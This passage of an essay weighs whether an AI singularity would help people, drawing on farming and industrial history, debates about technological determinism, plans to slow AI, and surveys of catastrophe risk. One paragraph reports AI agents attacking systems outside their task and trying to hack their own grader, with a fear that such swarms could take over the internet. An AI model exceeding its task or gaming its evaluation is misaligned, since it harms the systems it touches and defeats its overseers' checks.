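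In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two. They estimated the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their bones and compared each with the height expected from the person's DNA. Relative to the hunter-gatherers before them, early farmers were 3.82 centimetres shorter than expected. If there were no real effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres and that probability rose to 12 per cent. This adjustment probably removes some of the real effect, as they point out, but only 23 of the skeletons came from before farming, and the genetic scores explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in height.

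A larger study found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and that genes accounted for at least part of the difference. For this study, *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) measured the thigh bones of 659 people from across western Eurasia. In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) examined 3,507 skeletons and found that in some regions average body size had begun to fall before people farmed. In the Levant and China, where people first domesticated many of their own crops, body size stayed fairly stable.

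Farming may have harmed the health of early European farmers, but the harm was probably smaller than archaeologists used to think, and it didn't happen everywhere. There is even less evidence that farming improved their health. Where it did stunt people, they recovered very slowly. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, describe six thousand years of gradual recovery in central and south-east Europe.

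Early farming may also have harmed some people more than others. Scimex's *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people* summarises a study of 1,535 early farmers, which found that women in north-central Europe were short even though their genetic scores for height were the same as men's. The researchers suggest that these communities may have looked after boys better than girls.

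Farming, then, was at best a mixed blessing for people alive at the time. For humanity as a group it was an enormous success, since there are now about two thousand times as many of us as when it began. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare impartially could approve of it from the start, as long as the extra lives were worth living, even if each was a little worse than a forager's. Without farming there would also have been no writing, cities or modern medicine, but these came too late to help people in Neolithic villages.

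### Sixty years of waiting

The benefits of industrialisation took decades rather than thousands of years to reach workers, but many of the first industrial workers died before then. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period of slow wage growth after him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

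Allen thinks both periods were part of one process. The new technology needed a great deal of capital for machines, buildings and railways, so the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to over 20. Owners of capital saved and invested much of their profit. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with output. If he is right, the gains eventually reached workers because the economy had more and more machines that needed people to work with them.

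Other economic historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark calculates that wages rose faster than Allen thinks and that output grew more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than the older one in some ways and worse in others, and that even in Clark's figures, wages stop rising for a time.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, revisited the question with newer data. He estimates that output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840. He reports that real wages rose over the same period by 18 per cent using Allen's own price index, 35 per cent in a series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5 per cent in Clark's. So wages lagged far behind output, nearly kept up or overtook it, depending on the series. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates.

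He still rejects Engels' claim that employers took the gains. Cotton cloth was getting cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. A mill owner who kept wages the same was therefore spending a larger share of the cloth's price on wages, while the workers could afford hardly any more food. Measured against the price of what they produced, workers' share of national income rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, though Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. The share going to profits also rose, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

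Allen and Crafts therefore agree that ordinary workers gained little for two generations, but disagree about why. Allen thinks the owners took most of the gains, while Crafts thinks there were few gains to take, since output per worker rose by only 16 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. Crafts adds that the population was growing more than twice as fast as the old economy could have supported without wages falling, and estimates that such growth would once have cut wages by about a quarter. So even a small rise in wages was an achievement, though it would not have helped weavers who had lost their trade to power looms.

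A pause after a singularity would be much shorter if the only delay were the time it takes to build up capital. Britain's total output roughly tripled during Allen's sixty years, and an economy that doubled every month would triple in about seven weeks, so people might hardly notice the pause. But workers also needed time to learn new trades, organise unions and win the vote, and none of these would happen hundreds of times faster just because the economy grew that much faster.

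### Longer lives, but mostly later

The biggest gains from industry came long after Engels wrote. The historian James Riley estimates that average life expectancy across the world was about 29 in 1800 and only 32 in 1900. It is now about 73. In England and Wales, about 150 of every thousand babies died before their first birthday in the 1840s. The rate was about the same in the 1890s, after half a century of rising wages, but has since fallen to about four per thousand.

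These gains are so large that hardly anyone now would choose to be born in 1800 instead. Growth helped pay for the clean water and vaccines behind them, but growth alone didn't provide these. An observer in 1840 who looked back on the first sixty years of the industrial revolution would have had good reason to doubt that it was making life better, but would have been wrong to expect the same of the next 180 years.

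This is the comparison's best evidence for optimism, but it comes from the descendants of survivors, mostly those whose countries industrialised early or later caught up.

### Those who lost

Industrial states used their new power to conquer others. According to the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Europeans occupied or controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and more than 84 per cent by 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed at least 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost about fifty of its own men. The Sudanese were so badly outmatched because they had come late to industrial growth, not because they were less intelligent or less brave.

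Hanson thinks robots well integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us, just as short people don't conspire to murder tall ones. But short and tall people are about equally powerful. Trade between industrial states and the places they conquered didn't prevent the conquests, and was often the reason for them.

Being useful to the economy didn't always help people, either. British mills got most of their cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. The mills' demand for cotton made slavery more profitable, and the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The industrial economy depended on their work as much as on the mill workers', but enslaved people couldn't refuse to work or leave for a better employer.

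### Workers or horses?

Working horses are the most alarming comparison for people who hope to live alongside superintelligent machines. Early industrial growth increased demand for horses, because goods carried between towns by rail still had to be hauled to and from the stations. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners had sent many to slaughter and bred few replacements.

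Anyone looking at the record in 1900 would have seen sixty years in which better engines meant more work for horses. The record of machines and human wages since 1840 could mislead us in the same way. Hanson explains in his IEEE Spectrum article that a machine can do part of a job and make the remaining human part more valuable, as car factories raised the pay of designers and machinists. It can also replace people, as cars replaced saddle makers and stable hands. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses, but he sees no reason why this must continue. If machines could do every task more cheaply than people, wages would fall so low that most people couldn't live on them.

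Clark makes a similar point about horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). They could always have kept working at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

Whether people would be more like the workers of 1840 or the horses of 1920 depends largely on how many tasks still need a human. If some important tasks do, the people who can perform them could be very well paid, but relying on them would also slow economic growth. The fastest growth Hanson describes requires machines that replace almost everyone, so the faster the leap, the more our position would resemble that of the horses.

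Unlike horses, people have the big advantage of being able to own things. Hanson expects the wealth of people who own land and businesses to grow about as fast as the economy, and thinks even a small part of it would let people live comfortably. But the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth, so many would need a share of somebody else's. The machines might be poor as well. Copying a mind would be so cheap that Hanson expects the number of machines to grow faster than the economy, until each earned barely enough to pay for its hardware and power. If the machines could feel, an impartial judge would have to ask, as we did about the first farmers, whether a huge increase in numbers makes up for worse lives.

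Ordinary people got a share of the gains from industry partly because powerful people needed them. Employers needed their work, so workers could bargain by striking. Governments needed them to pay taxes and, in wartime, to serve as soldiers. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, the British army had to reject large numbers of volunteers from industrial cities as unfit. The government set up a committee to find out why, and within a few years Parliament had allowed local councils to provide school meals and required them to have doctors examine schoolchildren. In 1918, the last year of the First World War, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 who had served in the war.

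Need was not the only reason, since reformers also campaigned for children and the poor because they thought it was right. In 1908 Parliament gave pensions to people over 70, who were never going to fight and had mostly stopped working. Many horses in America today are also well looked after, though few of them work. But most of those pensioners had children and grandchildren who worked and could vote, and humans decide how many horses to keep.

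After a singularity, machines might do the work, fight the wars and produce the wealth that governments tax. People might still have votes and property, but these only help if whoever holds power respects them, and a strike by workers nobody needs would put little pressure on anyone. The mill workers of 1840 were poor and most had no vote, but the mills stopped when they walked out, as many did in the general strike of 1842.

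## Does the outcome depend on human choices?

Workers may one day be unable to bargain by striking, which is a reason to settle the terms of a singularity before it happens. Some writers, known as technological determinists, think people can't do this because technology will take much the same course whatever anyone decides. Others think the choices people make over the next few years will largely determine how good the result is.

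The two sides are often answering different questions. One is whether a singularity will happen at all. Another is when and how it will happen, such as in 2028 or 2040, in secret or in public, and with or without safety tests. A third is how good the result will be. A woman who is eight months pregnant will soon give birth whether or not anyone prepares, but it matters a great deal whether a midwife is there.

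The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

### Inventions that arrive in pairs

The boldest recent case for determinism comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever we choose now. They think we are less like a ship's captain than like a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but these only delay the water. (Barnett is the writer who urged people to stop relying on analogies about AI, so it is only fair to judge the essay by its evidence and not by the stream.)

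Much of the evidence concerns inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) suggested that such cases make technology look like biological evolution, and that if we could run history again, the same inventions might appear in much the same order.

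Barnett and colleagues add that whole civilisations converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities with street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies.

The paired inventions show that individual inventors matter less than we tend to think. Without Bell, we would still have telephones. But Hall and Héroult both needed cheap electricity, which they had because other people had spent years building better generators. Invention came quickly once the conditions were in place, but that is little evidence about whether people could have prevented those conditions. The conditions for advanced AI include chip factories and data centres that cost many billions of dollars, and somebody has to decide to build each one.

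Even if determinists are right that every civilisation eventually reaches the same technologies, it can matter enormously who gets there first. Over 10,000 years, the Aztec and Spanish civilisations had become broadly alike, but the Aztecs had no steel, guns or ocean-going ships. People in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures but, as far as archaeologists know, never a cart, probably because they had no animals to pull one. The remaining differences between the two civilisations helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs within two years.

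People can use the same technology to very different effect. North and South Korea have had access to the same scientific knowledge since their separation in 1945, but South Koreans now live roughly ten years longer than North Koreans and are many times richer. In *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (geopolitique.eu, 2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu accepts that technology has made most people far better off than they were 300 years ago, but says that little of this was automatic and that it depended on institutions, the kind of technology and who controlled it.

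Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation would be good, because it would bring abundance and cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. The stream analogy doesn't support this separate claim. Keller is also a determinist, but replies in *Water Above the Ocean* that citizens whose labour the government doesn't need won't necessarily have great lives. *Human agency at stake* likewise accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that it can lead to different outcomes.

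Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay or regulate a technology. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to do it. But if people can choose the timing, they can delay automation and use the extra time, for instance, to learn how to align the machines.

### The pressure to keep up

Competition is a better argument for determinism than cases where people independently invented the same thing. Even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person to operate it, but a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without human cleaners. Barnett and colleagues think firms that keep people in such jobs will lose to firms that don't, and that a country which refuses advanced AI will quickly fall behind other countries.

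They use this to explain why people seem to have controlled some technologies. Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal and gas could also supply electricity. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so states kept building them despite efforts to prevent it. On this account, we can give up a technology only when we have a good substitute or when it offers no large and quick advantage, and neither is true of AI.

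In January 2026, Amodei made a similar argument in the essay that called AI a rite of passage. He wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He said the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented. If one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to enforce a deal with them. At most, he hoped to keep advanced chips from autocracies for a few years so that democracies could be a little more careful.

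The same essay contains a good reason to doubt this. Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power because he thinks its supporters mistake a neat argument about incentives for proof. The claim that rival states will never agree to slow down rests on the same kind of argument. We know more about how states behave than about how superintelligent machines would, and states often do fail to cooperate, but they have also signed and kept treaties restricting weapons they badly wanted.

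### A result nobody chooses

People could also lose control through competition, without any AI system turning against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen even if AI improves in small steps.

One argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, partly because we steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without us. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, so it is largely a system of people making things for other people. People can buy coffee because strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it. If machines do all that work, most of the money no longer goes to people, and businesses have less reason to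 produce what people want.

A loss in one area makes a loss in another harder to resist. Voters might tax machines to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from the machines could use their growing wealth to influence the voters. Even the expectation of automation can lead to more of it. A student who thinks AI will soon do all accounting won't train as an accountant, and a firm that can't find accountants has to use AI.

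Sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose ten companies employ people to check the decisions of their AI systems. A company that dismisses its checkers saves £5 million a year, but makes the economy a little harder to control, which costs each of the ten companies £1 million. Whatever the others do, a company is £4 million better off if it dismisses its checkers. But if all ten do it, each saves £5 million and loses £10 million.

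Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe form of the outcome. In the mild form, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or government payments, but have less and less say over the economy. In the severe form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues call this permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, and they don't think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent it. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

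This view is similar to determinism and pessimistic, since people make every decision and still don't get to choose the outcome. But people could change the outcome by coordinating. In the example of the checkers, a law that made all ten companies keep their checkers would leave every one of them better off, which no company could achieve alone. Kulveit makes this point against the Mechanize essay, arguing that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now but could become more of one, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose among the technologies open to it.

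How much hope this offers depends on who is harmed. In the example, the companies are harmed, so they have reason to ask for the law. If only the public were harmed, the companies might spend some of their savings on lobbying against it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who had lost their jobs but could still vote might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that they should do so early, while their votes still have influence.

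### Cloning, encryption and the bomb

The record of attempts to restrain technology is mixed. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. The science kept improving. A team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells in 2013, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Yet nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, even where it is legal.

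Barnett and colleagues concede that this seems to be a counterexample, but point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Their reply is fair, since a clone of a great physicist would need at least twenty years to grow up and might not choose to work in physics. Parents also have little reason to want the technology, and they have a strong reason to fear it because cloned animals often die young.

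Restraint failed with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then gave up. Meanwhile, his supporters printed the program's code as a book, because the government didn't restrict book exports. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with a warrant unscramble a conversation, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

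Once a company publishes an AI model, anyone can copy it, as they could the encryption program PGP. But Zimmermann wrote PGP on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading AI model takes a vast number of advanced chips. Governments can therefore hope to control the training of new models, but they have much less hope of recalling one that is already on the internet.

Nuclear weapons are a more useful test than either, because they give an enormous advantage and nothing can replace them. Barnett and colleagues count them as a failure of control. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, and luck helped us survive them, but treaties and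 inspections greatly affected how many there are and who has them.

People can also shape a technology without holding it back. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to the Mechanize essay that people can speed up safer or more useful technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* notes that refrigerators can run on gas, and that ours run on electricity because the power industry influenced what people bought. Both kinds keep food cold, so this choice made little difference to anyone's life. Choices about AI would matter more if they determined, for example, whether a system obeys a court or only its owner.

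### How big is the target?

Even if people can influence how things turn out, they might not need to if most of the futures in which we survive are about as good as they could be. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare reaching an excellent future to sailing to an island. Even a careless crew can easily reach a big island close to the harbour. They conclude that the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible.

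They call a future near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best one we could realistically achieve, and mostly-great if it has at least half. They explain "half" with a gamble. If you would rather take a 50–50 chance of a near-best future or early extinction than be certain of some other future, that other future is less than half as good as the near-best one.

To test their claim, they imagine a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live as they please, all of them wonderfully happy. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and machines suffer very little. It sounds hard to improve on, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several ways in which it could still lack most of what matters:

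- There may be vast numbers of digital minds, and people may own them as they own software today. But if the digital minds get full voting rights instead, they could soon outvote everyone else, and something valuable about human life might disappear.
- People may fill the world with blissful minds that never achieve or understand anything. If only happiness matters, this is splendid, and if knowledge and friendship matter as well, it is a terrible waste.
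- Civilisation may stay around one star when it could have filled a galaxy with good lives.

Their explanation is that value may work more like multiplication than addition. If a future's value $V$ depends on $n$ factors, each between zero and one, then

$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_n$$

Suppose a society scores a perfect 1 on nine out of ten factors but only 0.05 on the other. Its average score is about 0.9, but its value is 0.05. A slave-owning society that was admirable in every other respect would be a bit like this.

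A lot depends on whether value multiplies in this way. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the formula's factors never fall below zero, although we could easily produce a future that is worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering. If so, avoiding the worst futures might deserve more effort than reaching the best. The paper also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth almost nothing compared with a near-best one. This could be a reason to work harder on the future or, equally, to distrust the formula.

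The argument also depends on the standard we use to judge outcomes. The common-sense utopia would be wonderful for people now alive, and few of them would accept a 40 per cent chance of extinction to get something better. They would lose nothing if the galaxy stayed empty. The target looks small mainly to someone who judges impartially and counts all the lives that might have existed.

Even then, a small target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. But engineers agree on what counts as flying, whereas people may not agree on what makes a future good. Environmentalists might want to leave most planets wild, while people who want as many happy lives as possible would settle them all.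 If either group got what it wanted, the other would think the target had been missed.

### A plan for slowing down

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for how people could choose a better outcome. In an earlier scenario, the group had predicted that the race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It stresses that its new scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation and not a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and put off superintelligence until 2040.

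Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that everything depends on China, which might overtake America if America slowed AI development alone. The two countries don't trust each other, so a deal to slow down together has to work even if both try to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. They would also trace existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of these chips.

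The missing 1.5 per cent of chips limits how long the delay can safely last. A country that hid all of them would have about one sixty-seventh of the world's computing power, so it would need more than five years to do what all the world's chips could do in a month. A secret project could therefore eventually make progress, though the group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and software would also make cheating easier over time, until a small laboratory could train a dangerous system.

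Alexander thinks an even greater danger of going too slowly is that the agreement would collapse. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A delay until 2040 would need the agreement with China to last much longer than the one with Iran, under at least two American presidents.

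The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while China and everyone else act in their own interests. Alexander is open about this. China might well agree to the plan, since it is behind in the race and would gain from an enforced tie. But an American president would have to give up a lead, and nothing in the plan would make a president want to do that. The plan does show that a deal is technically possible, which is a useful answer to people who say one can't be enforced.

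### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's position changed a lot during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government could block any that failed. That month, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said he felt as if he were in a car with an accelerator and no brake. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

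By September, Amodei (2026) was saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And in an episode known by the name of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

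He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, having companies in democracies agree on limits, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

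He was not proposing to stop, and he expected progress still to seem fast. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause, so models above a certain level of ability would need evidence of safety before going further. He also said any deal with authoritarian states must address the risk of secret cheating. So he hadn't answered his own argument from January, but he had come to think the danger was great enough to make an agreement worth attempting.

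In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that his company responded to this risk by delaying the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks and promising to wait 14 days before using any new model to research the abilities of the next. Amodei also wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can build its own successor without human involvement.

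Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but thinks governments should set the pace. Karpf considers Anthropic an odd choice for that role because it is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

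Governments responded less favorably to the September proposal than rivals did. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported it. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

This is some evidence against the determinists. In January slowing down seemed untenable, and by the autumn the heads of four leading companies favoured it, so people's sense of what is politically possible can change within a year. But these leaders have so far changed their words more than their actions. Anthropic's delay is six weeks, whereas under Plan A the whole world would delay for about ten years.

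### Does a child choose to grow?

The growing-up analogy can support either side. Children get taller whether or not they want to, which makes a singularity look inevitable. But how they are treated affects how they turn out, which makes the outcome look like our responsibility. Amodei expresses both ideas in his January essay, calling humanity's rite of passage "inevitable" and ending by saying that our survival will depend on our character.

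The fact that children inevitably grow up doesn't show that AI will inevitably advance. A child grows because of processes inside its own body, while AI becomes more capable because people pay for chips and run the training. If everyone at the AI companies stopped work for a year and the computers were switched off, no model would be any more capable at the end of it. People continue the work partly because they fear that others will do it first. Perhaps that fear is too strong to overcome, but it comes from rivalry between companies and states, and childhood is no evidence about that. (John Smart would disagree, since he thinks civilisations have a built-in course of development.) Even with children, people decide whether to have them, and growing up is inevitable only after that.

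The comparison with growing up works better for responsibility. In an experiment that began in Bucharest in 2001, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 young children living in orphanages to foster families. At four and a half, those in foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others, and children who had moved before the age of two generally gained the most. Nobody could choose whether the children grew up, but the care they received and its timing still made a difference. Similarly, even someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming has good reason to care who trains it, how carefully and how soon.

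But an AI company that slows down may lose its customers to a faster rival, however good its intentions. Parents don't usually face this kind of competition when they take longer to teach a child manners. Amodei's appeal to character therefore leaves out much of the problem. The ten companies that dismissed their checkers could all have had decent people in charge. Most of the responsibility lies with those who can make rules for every developer at once, who at the moment are mainly the governments of the United States and China.

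## How should risk and irreversibility be weighed?

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to slow AI down, some people would die before the arrival of cures that would otherwise have come in time to help them. Whether the delay would be worth those deaths depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much waiting would reduce that likelihood. Experts have published many estimates of the likelihood but hardly any of how much waiting would reduce it.

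### What AI researchers expect

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but few were certain. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. On one question, about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5 per cent. The average was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very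 high answers.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10 per cent and the average had risen to 18.3 per cent. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

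These researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have moved in two years, but the surveys' questions were different.

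In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the early summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 2 per cent. If AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is the scenario more relevant to a singularity, the median estimate is 10 per cent.

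The panel has tended to underestimate how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score on a set of very hard programming problems of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The mistake was about speed, not danger, but the same experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely.

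### Names and numbers

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and several others then gave their own estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

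The nonprofit Palisade Research then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the risk was at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found these people through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

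Others think the danger is tiny. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 per cent. It also reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5 per cent, and attribute about three of those five percentage points to AI.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can test predictions of an AI apocalypse, and that scientific claims must be open to disproof. She is right that there is no record to check them against, but the same is true of a low estimate of the risk, such as 0.01 per cent. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, objects more specifically that making a deadly virus is like building a Lego model without instructions,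 where one piece out of order ruins the whole thing. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could easily kill everyone with a plague, but it does less to address the fear that AI will gradually take control of companies, armies and governments.

### Why the answers vary so much

Some of the variation comes from wording. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median when the question was about AI advances in general. Yet losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from that cause can't be more likely than one from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording made as much difference as the fourteen months between the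 last two surveys.

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will outdo people vary with how the question is asked. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2098.

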